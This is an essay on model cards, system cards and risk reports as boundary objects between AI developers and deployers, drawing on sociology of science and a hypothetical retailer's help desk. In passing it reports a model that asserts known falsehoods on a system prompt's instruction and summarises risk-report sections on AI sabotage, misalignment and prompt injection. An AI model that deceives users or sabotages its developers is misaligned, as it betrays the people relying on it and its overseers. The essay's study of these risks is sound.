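# Model documentation as a boundary object between AI developers and deployers

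## Model cards, system cards and the people who write and read them

Model documentation is the written material that accompanies an AI model and describes its purpose, how its makers tested it, where it fails and what risks they see in it. It passes between developers, the organisations or people who train or adapt models and release them to others, and deployers, those who use someone else's model in a product, service or workplace. Developers publish three main kinds of document. A model card is a short, structured sheet on a model's intended use, training, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document, published at release, that covers a model together with its safeguards and safety tests. A risk report explains how likely a developer judges its models are to cause severe harm, and why.

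Suppose a retailer wants a language model to answer customers' questions about deliveries, refunds and warranties. The retailer did not train the model, so it has to judge from the developer's documents whether the model is fit for the job. In September 2026 one candidate would have been Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic. The main document to consult would have been Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and its sibling, Claude Mythos 5.1. Its contents list runs to page 210, and the four-page summary at the front includes several findings that matter to a help desk. Anthropic reports that the model complies more often than its recent predecessors with a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) asking it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. On factual questions without reference material, it declines to answer less often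 than the earlier Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. It is also Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read.

These results don't settle the matter for the retailer. Extra wrong answers on general knowledge may matter little if the model will work from the shop's own policy pages, but a great deal otherwise. Anthropic reports injection results for coding, computer use and browser use, but not for a chat window on a shop's website. Its testers found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own site, because of safety instructions in the system prompt there, but the retailer will write its own prompt. Most of the safety findings in the summary are for Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards that Anthropic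 reserves for vetted customers, while the retailer would get Fable 5.1.

The retailer can still file the card, record that it did its due diligence and go ahead. Anthropic has disclosed what it found. The central question about model documentation is whether the document has helped the two act well together or has only made it look that way.

### From the developer to the end user

A deployed model usually involves more than two parties. A developer trains a base model on a large body of general text. The same developer, or another one, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples so that it can hold a conversation, write code or handle insurance claims. A hosting platform stores the resulting model for download, or runs it and sells access. A software firm builds a product around it, adding a system prompt, a connection to company data, filters and a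 chat window. A retailer buys the product, and a customer uses it to ask about a late parcel, probably without knowing the name of anyone further up the chain.

One organisation can hold several of these positions. A software firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model is a deployer to the laboratory that trained the model and a developer to the retailer, so it has one set of documents to read and another to write.

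Every link in the chain can also change the behaviour that the documents further up describe. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, repeat a common comparison of the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. They argue that much of a deployed model's safety comes from the parts around it, such as filters, monitoring and human oversight. *FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018), had already pointed out that a system of safe components may be unsafe, and that it may be possible to build a safe system out of unsafe ones. A model card alone therefore can't establish whether the retailer's help desk is safe.

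Developers write for deployers who did not run the tests, and they themselves mostly cannot see the uses they write about. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it knows less about how outside organisations use its leading model than about how its own staff use it.

### The short card

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. The paper proposed that every released model should come with a record of one to two pages. It was a response to errors that had come to light only after systems were in use and the people affected complained. Researchers had shown, for example, that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women, than on others. Machine learning had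 no equivalent of the datasheets that makers of electronic components publish to show how a part performs under different conditions.

The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, the developer also lists out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues borrowed this idea from warning labels on food and toys, and give the example of a model that is not for texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Factors are whatever might make performance vary, such as the people in the data, the camera or the lighting. In the quantitative analyses, the developer breaks down the results by those factors, singly and in combination, because a good average can hide a bad result for older women or for dark rooms.

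Two sample cards show how this works. The first is for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its developers intend it for light uses such as finding cheerful pictures in an album, and they rule out using it to detect emotion. Their tests showed that when the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model suits tasks where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence. The second card is for a classifier that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues use this change to argue for a new card with each release. The classifier's developers also rule out fully automated moderation. A programmer at a newspaper could act on that immediately by having a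 human moderator review comments before they are deleted.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" listed the intended readers of a model card as machine-learning practitioners, other model developers, software developers building products, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, technically informed individuals and the people whom a model affects. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that model reporting would "hold different meaning" for people in different positions. They gave the example of a surveillance system, whose operators may care most that it misses nobody, while the people under its cameras may care most that it does not flag them by mistake. They advised developers to report every type of error and explain which ones they had prioritised.

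"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also acknowledges that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its author's honesty. It says that standardisation is unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon, whether they mislead deliberately or not. It recommends outside audits alongside cards, and leaves to later research how different readers interpret cards.

The IBM proposal had appeared two months earlier, in August 2018, and started from the commercial relationship. Arnold and colleagues based it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in telecommunications and transport, in which a supplier gives written assurance that a product meets a standard, often relying on its own tests. The provider of an AI service would fill in a FactSheet and the customer would examine it. The FactSheet covers the service as a whole because a customer who buys spoken translation may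 be using separate models to recognise speech, translate it and speak the result, without dealing with any of them directly. The IBM group also argued that the gap in expertise between the data scientists who build a service and the software developers who buy it made a standard format more important, as with nutrition labels. FactSheets were to be voluntary at first, but the group did not want suppliers to choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they could pick flattering ones.

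Hugging Face did much to make the model card the more familiar of the two. The company runs the Hub, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. The model card there is the README file that visitors see first on a model's page, so every uploaded model has a place for one. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* (2022), which Margaret Mitchell co-wrote, added a new template, an annotated version with instructions, and a tool for people who don't program. Mitchell and her co-authors hoped that cards could serve as "boundary objects", a sociologists' term for a shared thing that different groups each use in their own way, but conceded that it is difficult to make one document do so much. By mid-2025 the Hub held more than 1.7 million models, but Sidhpurwala and colleagues estimated that over half had incomplete documentation.

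### The long documents

A single chart can show most of a smile detector's errors, but no chart covers everything a general-purpose language model does, such as drafting contracts, debugging code and talking to people in distress. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard way to report test results, attributes part of this problem to the age of the original model card, whose guidance predates such models and whose template has no dedicated place for safety tests or risk assessments. Documents that cover a whole service have a different drawback, because a service may combine several models, and the results for each are then hard to separate.

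System cards developed in that gap. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone. Companies now use the name for different kinds of document and publish similar material under other names. Meta had 22 system cards by 2025, most of which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for a technical record of tests on a new model. Microsoft publishes comparable material as "Transparency Notes", and Google has kept the term "model card" for its Gemini models.

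The cards from OpenAI and Anthropic have become very long. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 came to 319 pages. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, the chapter on the most severe risks begins only on page 71. That card's contents list gives a rough idea of priorities. Hallucinations (confident false statements) get about one page, while monitorability (how well overseers can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning) gets about 28. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has some five pages on honesty and hallucinations, 27 on the model's welfare and 31 on catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. These are defensible choices for a company deciding whether a release could contribute to a disaster, but a retailer worried about invented refund rules would have divided the pages differently.

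The documents also change quickly. Anthropic corrected the June card two days after publishing it, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 now opens with a list of the corrections. They include figures in three sections that said "Mythos" instead of "Fable", which matters to a customer who can buy only Fable. Version 5.1 followed in September. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version, which came with another system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November as a website with a page for each section, a PDF copy and a change log at the top of the contents.

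Risk reports differ in schedule and scope. Anthropic's February 2026 report, the first under the current version of its safety policy, is about a hundred pages long, and the company expected to issue a new one every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those used only by its own staff, and assesses the company's security and safeguards as well as the models' abilities. It has a section on each of four dangers: sabotage by an AI model inside a powerful organisation; research so automated that it upsets the balance of power; known kinds of chemical or biological weapons; and novel kinds. Each section ends with an overall judgement of the risk, which for sabotage was "very low but not negligible".

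The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had grown to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report's section on misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) is a chain of numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. System cards build on these reports. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and referred readers to the August report for the reasoning.

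"Low" there refers to the odds of a global catastrophe, not the odds that a chatbot will promise a refund the shop does not give. Anthropic acknowledges in the February report that other risks matter too, and refers readers to its research and its Usage Policy for those. The Usage Policy is a third document for the retailer to read. It is an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids or restricts.

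### Readers on paper and in practice

The introductions to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card and its February risk report have no list of intended readers like the one in Mitchell and colleagues' paper. Anthropic describes both kinds of document as ways to communicate its risk assessments but does not say to whom. Designers of documentation have mostly had technical people in mind. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 proposals for documenting data, models and systems and sorted them by audience. Developers made up 61 per cent, decision makers 16, compliance officers 13 and end users 11. "Developers" here means technical staff who build or run AI, which includes the retailer's own engineers but not its managers and lawyers, who may well have the final say.

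Some people do read the long documents closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews system cards section by section as they come out, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he explains that after so many of them he concentrates on what is new. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that one has to skip things in a card of 319 pages. The expert readers include METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three of its staff assessed the August report's argument about misalignment. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal edition of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The retailer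 has only the public edition, from which Anthropic has removed some passages.

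## What a boundary object is and when a document counts as one

The term "boundary object", which Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues at Hugging Face applied to model cards, comes from a history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, covering 1907 to 1939. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer asked how people with very different aims had built a serious research collection together. They found that these people cooperated for three decades without ever agreeing on what the work was for.

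### The museum at Berkeley

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, staff and expeditions. She was an amateur collector who saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a record of it. Joseph Grinnell, whom she chose as director, was building a theory that changes in the environment drive natural selection. To show this, he needed many specimens, with exact notes on where and when each animal had lived. Amateur naturalists collected for the museum because they loved the expeditions and wanted scientific backing for conservation. Trappers brought in skins for money. The university's administrators valued the museum for the funds and prestige it attracted. Sociologists call each of these groups a social world, meaning that it has its own work, vocabulary and standards of good evidence.

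These differences caused trouble. In 1911 Alexander complained to Grinnell that it was next to impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal "without whacking him on the head". Two of the skulls she was writing about were broken. The damage hardly mattered to a trapper who cared only about the price of the skin, but Grinnell needed the animal intact.

Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success to standard methods and boundary objects. Grinnell, who set the methods, told collectors to number everything from an expedition in a single series, to give the altitude and county of each capture, to label even the contents of an animal's cheek pouches, and to "attend minutely to proper punctuation". Amateurs could follow these rules without knowing any biology or having an opinion on evolution, and biologists could rely on the notes years later. Grinnell had to make the rules strict enough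 to keep the notes useful, but not so fussy that they drove away collectors who already had to camp in the wilderness, catch small animals and bribe farmers.

The boundary objects were the things the groups shared: specimens, field notes, maps, even the state of California. Star and Griesemer define them as objects "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". A dead bobcat was income to the trapper, a piece of vanishing California to Alexander and evidence about a species' range to Grinnell, but all three could recognize it as the same animal.

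It helped that most of the groups shared the modest aim of preserving a record of the state's wildlife. Those who did not, such as the trappers, took part for cash, a limited kind of exchange that historians of science call a trading zone. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that groups can also arrive at a shared picture through means such as coercion or silencing, and they think that protocols which merely impose one group's vision on the rest are sure to fail. Their archival evidence includes far more from the managers, Grinnell and Alexander, than from collectors or trappers, so we know less about how well the arrangement suited those at the bottom.

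### Four types, and where a model card fits

Star and Griesemer found four types of boundary object at the museum, and did not think the list complete. A repository is an indexed collection, such as a library or the museum itself, from which each group takes what it needs without discussing its purposes with the others. An ideal type is a simplified description, such as the concept of a species, that matches no single case exactly but is good enough for everyone to work from. Coincident boundaries are a shared outline that each group fills in differently. The collectors' maps of California showed campsites and trails and the biologists' maps showed ecological "life zones", but both had the same state borders. A standardised form is a fixed set of headings for people who work far apart, like the sheet collectors filled in when they obtained an animal.

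A model card is most like a standardised form. Separate developers fill in the same headings, so a reader can compare their cards. The other types of boundary object have rough counterparts too. Hugging Face's Hub, which holds a vast number of cards, is a repository. A model's name can work as a coincident boundary. Anthropic and the retailer both talk about Fable 5.1, but Anthropic means a trained model and its test results, while the retailer means a chat window and a returns policy. A 200-page system card is less like a form, since each company chooses its own headings, and some readers use it as a small repository, reading only the part they want.

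Grinnell designed the museum's form and needed the answers himself. With model cards, however, researchers on the developers' side usually design the template, developers fill it in, and the retailer has to work with whatever information they provide. If retailers had designed the form, it would probably include a line on whether the model invents refund rules.

### Why flexibility is not enough

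The concept became very popular, but in *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), Star objected that most people had taken up only one of its three parts. They had adopted interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups can read the same object differently. The second part is that the object must fit the groups' information needs and the way they organise their work. The third is that people must move it back and forth between a loose version that the groups share and a precise version that suits one group's task. Star thought that many writers had mistaken this movement for interpretive flexibility.

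*The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online guide to the idea, explains that in Star's account, boundary objects arise when people from different communities have to collaborate, and so share an "information and work requirement" although their interests differ. Without such a requirement, two groups' different interpretations of the same thing do not make it a boundary object. Star and Griesemer's original article gives an example from an expedition to Mongolia, where palaeontologists prized certain fossil beds as scientific evidence. Local people held the beds sacred, used the fossils in geomancy, and dissolved them in liquid to drink. They kept the palaeontologists out. By Star's later standard, the fossils were not a boundary object, despite their different meanings to the two groups, because the groups had no shared work that required them.

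For a model card, the full process might start with the developer writing, under out-of-scope uses, that the model should not make final decisions about refunds. This is the loose version, which both sides can read. The retailer's engineers turn it into a rule that every refund above £50 goes to a member of staff, and its lawyers turn it into a sentence in the terms of service. A month later, staff notice that the model has been telling customers they will get small refunds that the shop does not give. They report this to the developer using the card's terms, and the developer rewrites the line or runs a new test. If the retailer only reads the line and files it, the rest of the process does not happen, even if the card can be interpreted in many ways.

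*Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), the French edition of the article, warns in its summary that boundary objects are not useful at every scale. A card that a laboratory writes for a few customers it knows may meet Star's conditions more easily than one written for everybody on the internet.

Star also observes, in a passage Samuel Moore quotes on his blog, that administrators or regulators often try to control the movement between the loose and precise versions and to make the two equivalent. A legal template for model documentation could have this effect if officials treated a completed form as proof that a particular use was safe.

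### Documents that people are supposed to use

In *The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice*, Levina and Vaast use "designated boundary object" for something an organisation makes and announces as a connection between two groups, even if nobody uses it. A "boundary object in use" is something that each group has built into its own work and that both recognise as shared. Their evidence comes from four months at a French insurer and nine months on a web project, with dozens of interviews at each.

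The insurer, "Insura", had about 4,000 employees, of whom 400 worked at headquarters and the rest in local sales teams. The marketing department produced posters for the sales agents, but the agents found them too abstract for their clients and made their own. Before presenting a new poster to the agents, one marketing employee said she would be lucky if they didn't throw tomatoes at her. Headquarters then built an intranet without asking the agents what they needed, and for six months the agents used it for little besides reporting their sales.

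It caught on only after Dominique, the former sales agent in charge of it, visited about 40 of the local teams. Based on what they told him, he added a page where agents could put questions to headquarters. He required the answers to be no longer than two paragraphs and to be online within 24 hours. The agents began to ask about things that mattered to them, and headquarters had to learn what those things were.

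In the web project, staff from a consultancy and a publisher wrote "use cases", which are descriptions of what users should be able to do on the new site. Over many meetings, they learned enough about each other's business to make these work. The consultancy then handed the use cases to its own graphic designers, who had joined late and had little contact with the client. The designers couldn't follow them and sometimes threw them in the bin. The use cases were therefore a boundary object in use between the consultants and the client, but only a designated one between the consultants and their own designers.

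The same system card might work well between Anthropic and METR, whose evaluators know the tests and the vocabulary, and be of no use to the retailer. Levina and Vaast argue that nobody can tell from an object's features alone whether groups will take it up. Clear headings and plain language may improve the chances, but the only way to find out whether readers have taken up a document is to watch what they do with it.

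### Documents that people are still arguing over

Some documents that groups rely on heavily to work together are not boundary objects. For *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, Lee (2007) spent more than 200 hours with a team designing a travelling exhibition about dogs for a natural history museum. The curators, educators, exhibit designers and builders had no settled way of working together, and many of their documents were attempts to establish one. Lee calls these documents boundary negotiating artifacts. In her view, a proper boundary object depends on standards that the groups already have, as the Berkeley specimens depended on Grinnell's rules.

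The curators, for instance, wrote a long text as the plan for the exhibition, but the educators treated it as raw material. They believed that visitors would read very little, so they cut and simplified the text, then replaced it with their own outline. One curator was stunned to find the museum's staff removing and changing whole concepts. A deployer could similarly treat a developer's statement of intended use as helpful background when the developer means it as a limit.

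Lee distinguishes five kinds of negotiating artifact. People make self-explanation artifacts, such as notes and journals, for themselves or close colleagues. They use inclusion artifacts, often sketches, to propose an idea to another group, and compilation artifacts, often tables, to give another group information it needs. They use structuring artifacts, such as the curators' text, to try to organise everyone's work. Borrowed artifacts are documents that one group takes from another and uses in ways the makers did not expect.

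On the dog project, a coordinator for the builders could not get the details he needed to plan the work, so he cut up other people's outlines, floor plan and sketches with scissors and pasted the pieces onto one sheet per exhibit. An engineer at the retailer who copies six rows of a system card into a spreadsheet is borrowing in much the same way. This may be a sensible use of the card, but the people who make a borrowed document are not responsible for making it intelligible to the borrower, and they may never learn how it was used.

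The short model card, with its nine headings, is arguably a settled standard. System cards look more like Lee's negotiating artifacts, because the companies do not agree on what to call them and proposals such as EvalCards are attempts to settle part of the format. That need not count against system cards, because Lee suggests that negotiating artifacts may be the predecessors of boundary objects and that they suit new and complicated work, which the assessment of AI models surely is.

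### Differences of vocabulary, meaning and interest

How much a document can do also depends on what separates its writer from its reader. In a 2004 article, the management scholar Paul Carlile distinguished three kinds of boundary and proposed a remedy for each: transferring, translating or transforming knowledge.

A difference in vocabulary is the easiest to deal with. Anthropic reports results for "indirect prompt injection", a phrase the retailer's manager has never seen. A one-line definition in the card is enough for the knowledge to transfer.

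A difference of meaning arises when both sides know the words but understand them differently. Suppose a card reports good results on "customer service tasks". The developer may mean that the model gave polite answers and completed the test scenarios, while the retailer takes it to mean that the model will follow the shop's own policy. A glossary won't help much, because neither side knows there is anything to look up. Somebody has to translate, with examples or in conversation. Lee describes a case from Beth Bechky's research at a maker of semiconductor equipment, where engineers made drawings that were clear to them but too abstract for the people who assembled the machines. The two groups resolved the misunderstandings by talking through the drawings or turning to something tangible.

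Interests can differ even when everyone understands everything. The retailer would like to see the attacks that got past the model's safeguards so that it can guard against them, but the developer would rather not publish a list of attacks that work. Rewriting the card will not settle this, because one side has to change what it does. For example, the developer might show the details to customers under a confidentiality agreement, or the retailer might pay for its own tests. Carlile calls this kind of change transformation.

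### Who has called AI documents boundary objects

Hugging Face makes the most cautious claim, that model cards "have the potential to serve as boundary objects". It reasons that a single document could be accessible to people with different backgrounds and goals, including developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and the people whom a model affects. This describes interpretive flexibility and a hope about access, but it does not identify any job that a student, an ethicist and a developer have to do together, which Star's condition about work requires. Hugging Face's tool for creating cards lets team members divide up the sections, but that helps only with writing the card. The Hub is more promising because people can discuss a card there as well as download it, so readers have at least a way to put questions to the developer.

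*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022), a Google paper on dataset documentation, makes the bolder claim that its cards "are designed as boundary objects". To find out what readers need, the researchers worked with 12 teams in a large technology company on 22 cards over two years. They also surveyed 191 people there about which information mattered most, and spent three days with 30 experts who create, use or review datasets. The experts easily came up with examples of terrible documentation but could not name an excellent one.

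Pushkarna and colleagues also found that people who produced datasets had a single, informal picture of their reader as someone who knew the field, had used similar data and had deep technical knowledge. Few actual readers matched this picture, and some were reviewers who would never use the dataset. In response, the team narrowed the audience for Data Cards to people who have to make a decision about a dataset and can get technical help if they need it. People who only use the finished product should have something else.

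This comes much closer to Star's conditions, because it starts from decisions that particular people have to make. Pushkarna and colleagues present two case studies to show Data Cards working as boundary objects. But the benefits they highlight in their introduction went to the people who made the cards. For instance, creators began to ask why so many values in their data were unknown, and saw that their team needed to agree on what its labelling terms meant. These gains are real, but a team can make them before any outsider opens the card. The 12 teams also belonged to the same company as many of their readers, who could presumably ask a colleague, whereas the retailer has no colleagues at Anthropic to ask.

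Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) report in *Model Cards Revisited* that model-hosting platforms promote model cards as boundary objects between developers and users. This remark is about what platforms promote, and it introduces a study of what cards contain, not how people use them. They also observe that engineers on Hugging Face and GitHub often both release their own models and build other people's into their systems. There may not be much of a boundary between two such engineers, so a card that works well for them could still fail with the retailer's lawyer.

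In Levina and Vaast's terms, all three publications are about designated boundary objects. Google's team came closest to showing one in use, though for datasets and mostly inside one company.

### Does the concept fit everything?

A sceptic might say that the label "boundary object" adds nothing, because almost any text has readers who understand it differently. Lee has some sympathy with this view. She complains that the term has become a catch-all that researchers attach to every artifact that moves between two groups.

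The objection is fair when people use the term to mean only interpretive flexibility, and Star spends much of her 2010 article protesting against that usage. It is much weaker against the full concept, because many things fail to qualify. Insura's posters failed because the sales agents ignored them, and the use cases failed with the graphic designers. The Mongolian fossils also fail, because there was no joint work.

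Scholars disagree about how to describe such failures. Bechky treats the engineers' drawings as boundary objects that were not always enough. Lee concludes that they were not boundary objects, because a boundary object by definition meets the information needs of every group involved. Lee's stricter usage seems better for model documentation, since otherwise a card that deployers cannot use would still count as a boundary object. But under this usage, one can apply the term only after looking at how people work, so the concept does not help much in predicting whether a new template will succeed.

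### Four checks

Star's conditions, and the later work on use, suggest four questions to ask of any evidence about model documentation.

1. Do both sides use the document? Downloads are weak evidence, because a retailer can open a card, file it and forget it. It is better to find a decision that would have gone differently without the card. The developer's side counts too: its own staff should be relying on the card when they answer customers or plan the next release.

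2. Does each side adapt it to its own work? The rule that refunds above £50 go to a member of staff would pass, and so would a newspaper's decision to put a human moderator behind the comment classifier. Pasting the developer's wording into a compliance file would not.

3. Do questions and corrections travel back? Anthropic's list of corrections to its June 2026 card shows a developer mending its own document, which is welcome, but deployers also learn things that the developer doesn't know. At Insura, headquarters had 24 hours to answer a sales agent. A deployer who finds that a card is wrong about its kind of use needs someone to tell, and some reason to expect a change.

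4. Does joint action succeed where meanings differ? This is the hardest to establish. If the developer and the retailer understand the card in the same way, a successful help desk shows only that they agree. If they understand it differently and all goes well, they may just have been lucky, or the retailer's own filters may have caught the mistakes. Good evidence would be a case in which researchers can show that the two sides meant different things by "suitable for customer service", and that the card still led the retailer to take the right precautions. Grinnell and the trappers never did agree about what a bobcat was for, but the museum could use the bobcat if it arrived with a label and an unbroken skull.

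## Trading zones: how groups cooperate without agreeing

Grinnell's dealings with the trappers were a trading zone, a term the historian of physics Peter Galison introduced for settings where groups with different concepts cooperate on a limited exchange. Research on boundary objects concentrates on the object that passes between the groups, while Galison and those who took up his idea look more at who talks to whom, in whose vocabulary, and whether either side could have refused.

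### The problem Galison set out to solve

In the 1960s, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists who hold rival theories cannot fully translate each other's concepts. For example, Newton and Einstein both used the word "mass", but Kuhn thought they meant different things by it, even at low speeds, where physicists can measure both in the same way. If he was right, it is hard to see how an experiment could decide between their theories.

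*Trading Zone*, an excerpt from Galison's 1997 book *Image and Logic*, describes how theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in twentieth-century physics worked together all the time. They did so even though they had separate journals and conferences and often disagreed about what existed and how to prove it. By Kuhn's criteria, they were distinct communities and should have struggled to understand each other even in years without a scientific revolution.

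Galison's example is a dispute over the electron in the early 1900s. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz believed that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, while Einstein started from how clocks and rulers measure time and length, and made no such assumption. Two experimenters, Kaufmann and Bucherer, measured the mass of fast electrons by sending them through electric and magnetic fields. The theorists all accepted that the results mattered to their theories, though Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the work properly. When Kaufmann's results contradicted his theory, Lorentz admitted to being "at the end of my Latin", meaning that he didn't know what to try next. The theorists could agree on how to use the photographic plates from these experiments without agreeing on what mass was.

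Anthropologists had described similar arrangements in ordinary trade. In one Colombian valley, some peasants believed that a banknote hidden in a godparent's hand at a christening would be baptized in place of the child. They believed that the note would then return to its owner after being spent, bringing other notes from the shopkeeper's pocket. The landowner who ran the shop thought of money in the usual commercial way, but the peasants could still buy eggs from him. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), Galison says such partners share a "thin description", which is enough to make the exchange but leaves out most of what the object means to either of them.

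People who trade regularly tend to develop a contact language. It may be only a jargon, which is a handful of shared terms. A pidgin is a simplified language with its own rules that nobody speaks as a first language, and a creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. Often one group starts the process by simplifying its speech for outsiders. The Motu of Papua New Guinea did this to exchange pots and sea products for game, and the colonial police later adopted and expanded the simplified Motu.

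Galison saw the same thing at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, where physicists and engineers developed radar during the Second World War. The physicists could describe microwaves with Maxwell's equations, but these were too cumbersome for everyday design. The radio engineers had quick rules for circuits, but the rules failed for microwaves, whose wavelengths are about the size of the components. The two groups worked together using the "equivalent circuit", an imaginary circuit of ordinary parts that gives the same output for a given input as the real microwave device. Engineers could calculate with it without using the field equations. Galison insists that the equivalent circuit was new to both groups, and so was not a translation. The work also changed how physicists thought, as when Julian Schwinger, who led much of the theoretical work, brought the engineers' habit of ignoring whatever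 doesn't affect the output to his later research on quantum electrodynamics.

### Four kinds of trade

In *Trading zones and interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and Gorman (2007) say that a new shared language is only one possible outcome of such cooperation. They classify trading zones by how far the groups merge into a single culture and how far they are forced to cooperate.

| | Groups merge | Groups stay different |
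|---|---|---|
| Mostly voluntary | Inter-language: biochemistry | Fractionated: a shared boundary object, or learning the other group's talk |
| Mostly forced | Subversive: Microsoft Windows | Enforced: rowers on a Roman galley |

*Building a Transdisciplinary Trading Zone* (Rosbach, 2010) describes four kinds of trading zone. In one, work between two sciences becomes a science of its own, as biochemistry did. In a subversive zone, one group's language gradually displaces the alternatives until using it is normal, as happened with Windows and VHS. In another, one group is forced to cooperate. Galley rowers, for example, learned just enough of their masters' language to obey orders, while the masters made no effort to learn theirs. In a fractionated zone, the groups cooperate willingly but stay distinct, sharing only part of their worlds.

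That fraction can be a boundary object, such as Grinnell's specimens, or it can be language. For language, Collins and colleagues use the term interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently in another group's language without being able to do its work. Harry Collins, a sociologist, acquired it by spending years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. By 2000 he could have a heated technical argument with the director of their main project about whether they understood the noise in their detectors well enough to build bigger ones. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, hypothesize that someone like this could in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone, though they say they did not really believe it when they began testing it.

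*On interactional expertise* objects that Collins's category risks putting activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on an equal footing. The same worry applies to a consultant who has learned the vocabulary of AI safety at conferences. Collins and Evans say that merely using the term does not show that anyone has the expertise.

### Ambassadors, recruits and deliverables

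Ten years later, *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) added four arrangements to the right-hand side of the table. Two of these, the ambassadorial model and referred expertise, are voluntary. In the ambassadorial model, a group sends a few members to live among another group and learn to speak for it at home. The gravitational-wave physicists did this with astronomers, whom they needed to point telescopes at the source of any possible signal. In a December 2016 email, one physicist told colleagues that the astronomers would rather receive too many alerts than too few. In referred expertise, a group recruits someone who brings an understanding of their old field, as when an astrophysicist joins the physicists.

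The other two belong in the enforced cell, even when everyone is paid and free to leave, because understanding is so one-sided. One is the specified deliverable, where the physicists might order a seismometer of a certain sensitivity for a certain spot. The installer need not know that a scientific instrument is nearby, or that physicists will use the readings to throw out data spoiled by ground vibrations. The customer has to supply all the understanding, because a supplier can deliver exactly what was ordered without knowing what it is for.

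Collins and colleagues learned the limits of this model when they hired a software firm to build a program for their own experiments. They expected the programmers to adjust it as they came to understand the research. The firm thought its job was to build what the researchers had specified in advance, and wanted extra money for anything else. The researchers eventually hired their own programmer. They concluded that when a customer cannot fully specify at the outset what expertise it needs, it should bring that expertise into its own team instead of buying it from outside.

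The last addition is multidisciplinary work, in which many specialists each contribute a piece without trying to understand the others' pieces. It can succeed only if a manager understands all the pieces well enough to fit them together, and Collins and colleagues doubt that this often happens.

### Where model documentation might belong

Assigning an arrangement to a cell does not explain why it works. Collins and colleagues share Lee's worry about loose uses of "boundary object" and warn in a footnote that the term should be doing "real explanatory work". Collins and Evans make much the same criticism of "trading zone", which in its "lite" version eases worries about communication without anyone examining how the communication happens. The placements below are therefore hypotheses, each with an expectation that evidence could contradict.

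A card that a developer voluntarily publishes on an open platform seems to belong in the fractionated cell, as a boundary object, because nobody compels either side or expects a retailer to become a machine-learning laboratory. Each side would probably understand its own use of the card and little of the other's. The retailer might obey a warning against automatic refunds without being able to explain the test behind it. This could work well until the retailer wants to do something the developer had not thought of when writing the card.

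If a regulator demands the card, the arrangement moves towards the enforced cell, although here the party under compulsion may be one of the richest companies in the world. The developer now owes the card to the regulator, and can complete every field without thinking about retailers. The forms will probably be complete, but the answers will probably follow the regulator's wording more closely than the deployer's problem. Because the regulator chose the questions, the card's usefulness depends heavily on whether the regulator understood what deployers needed.

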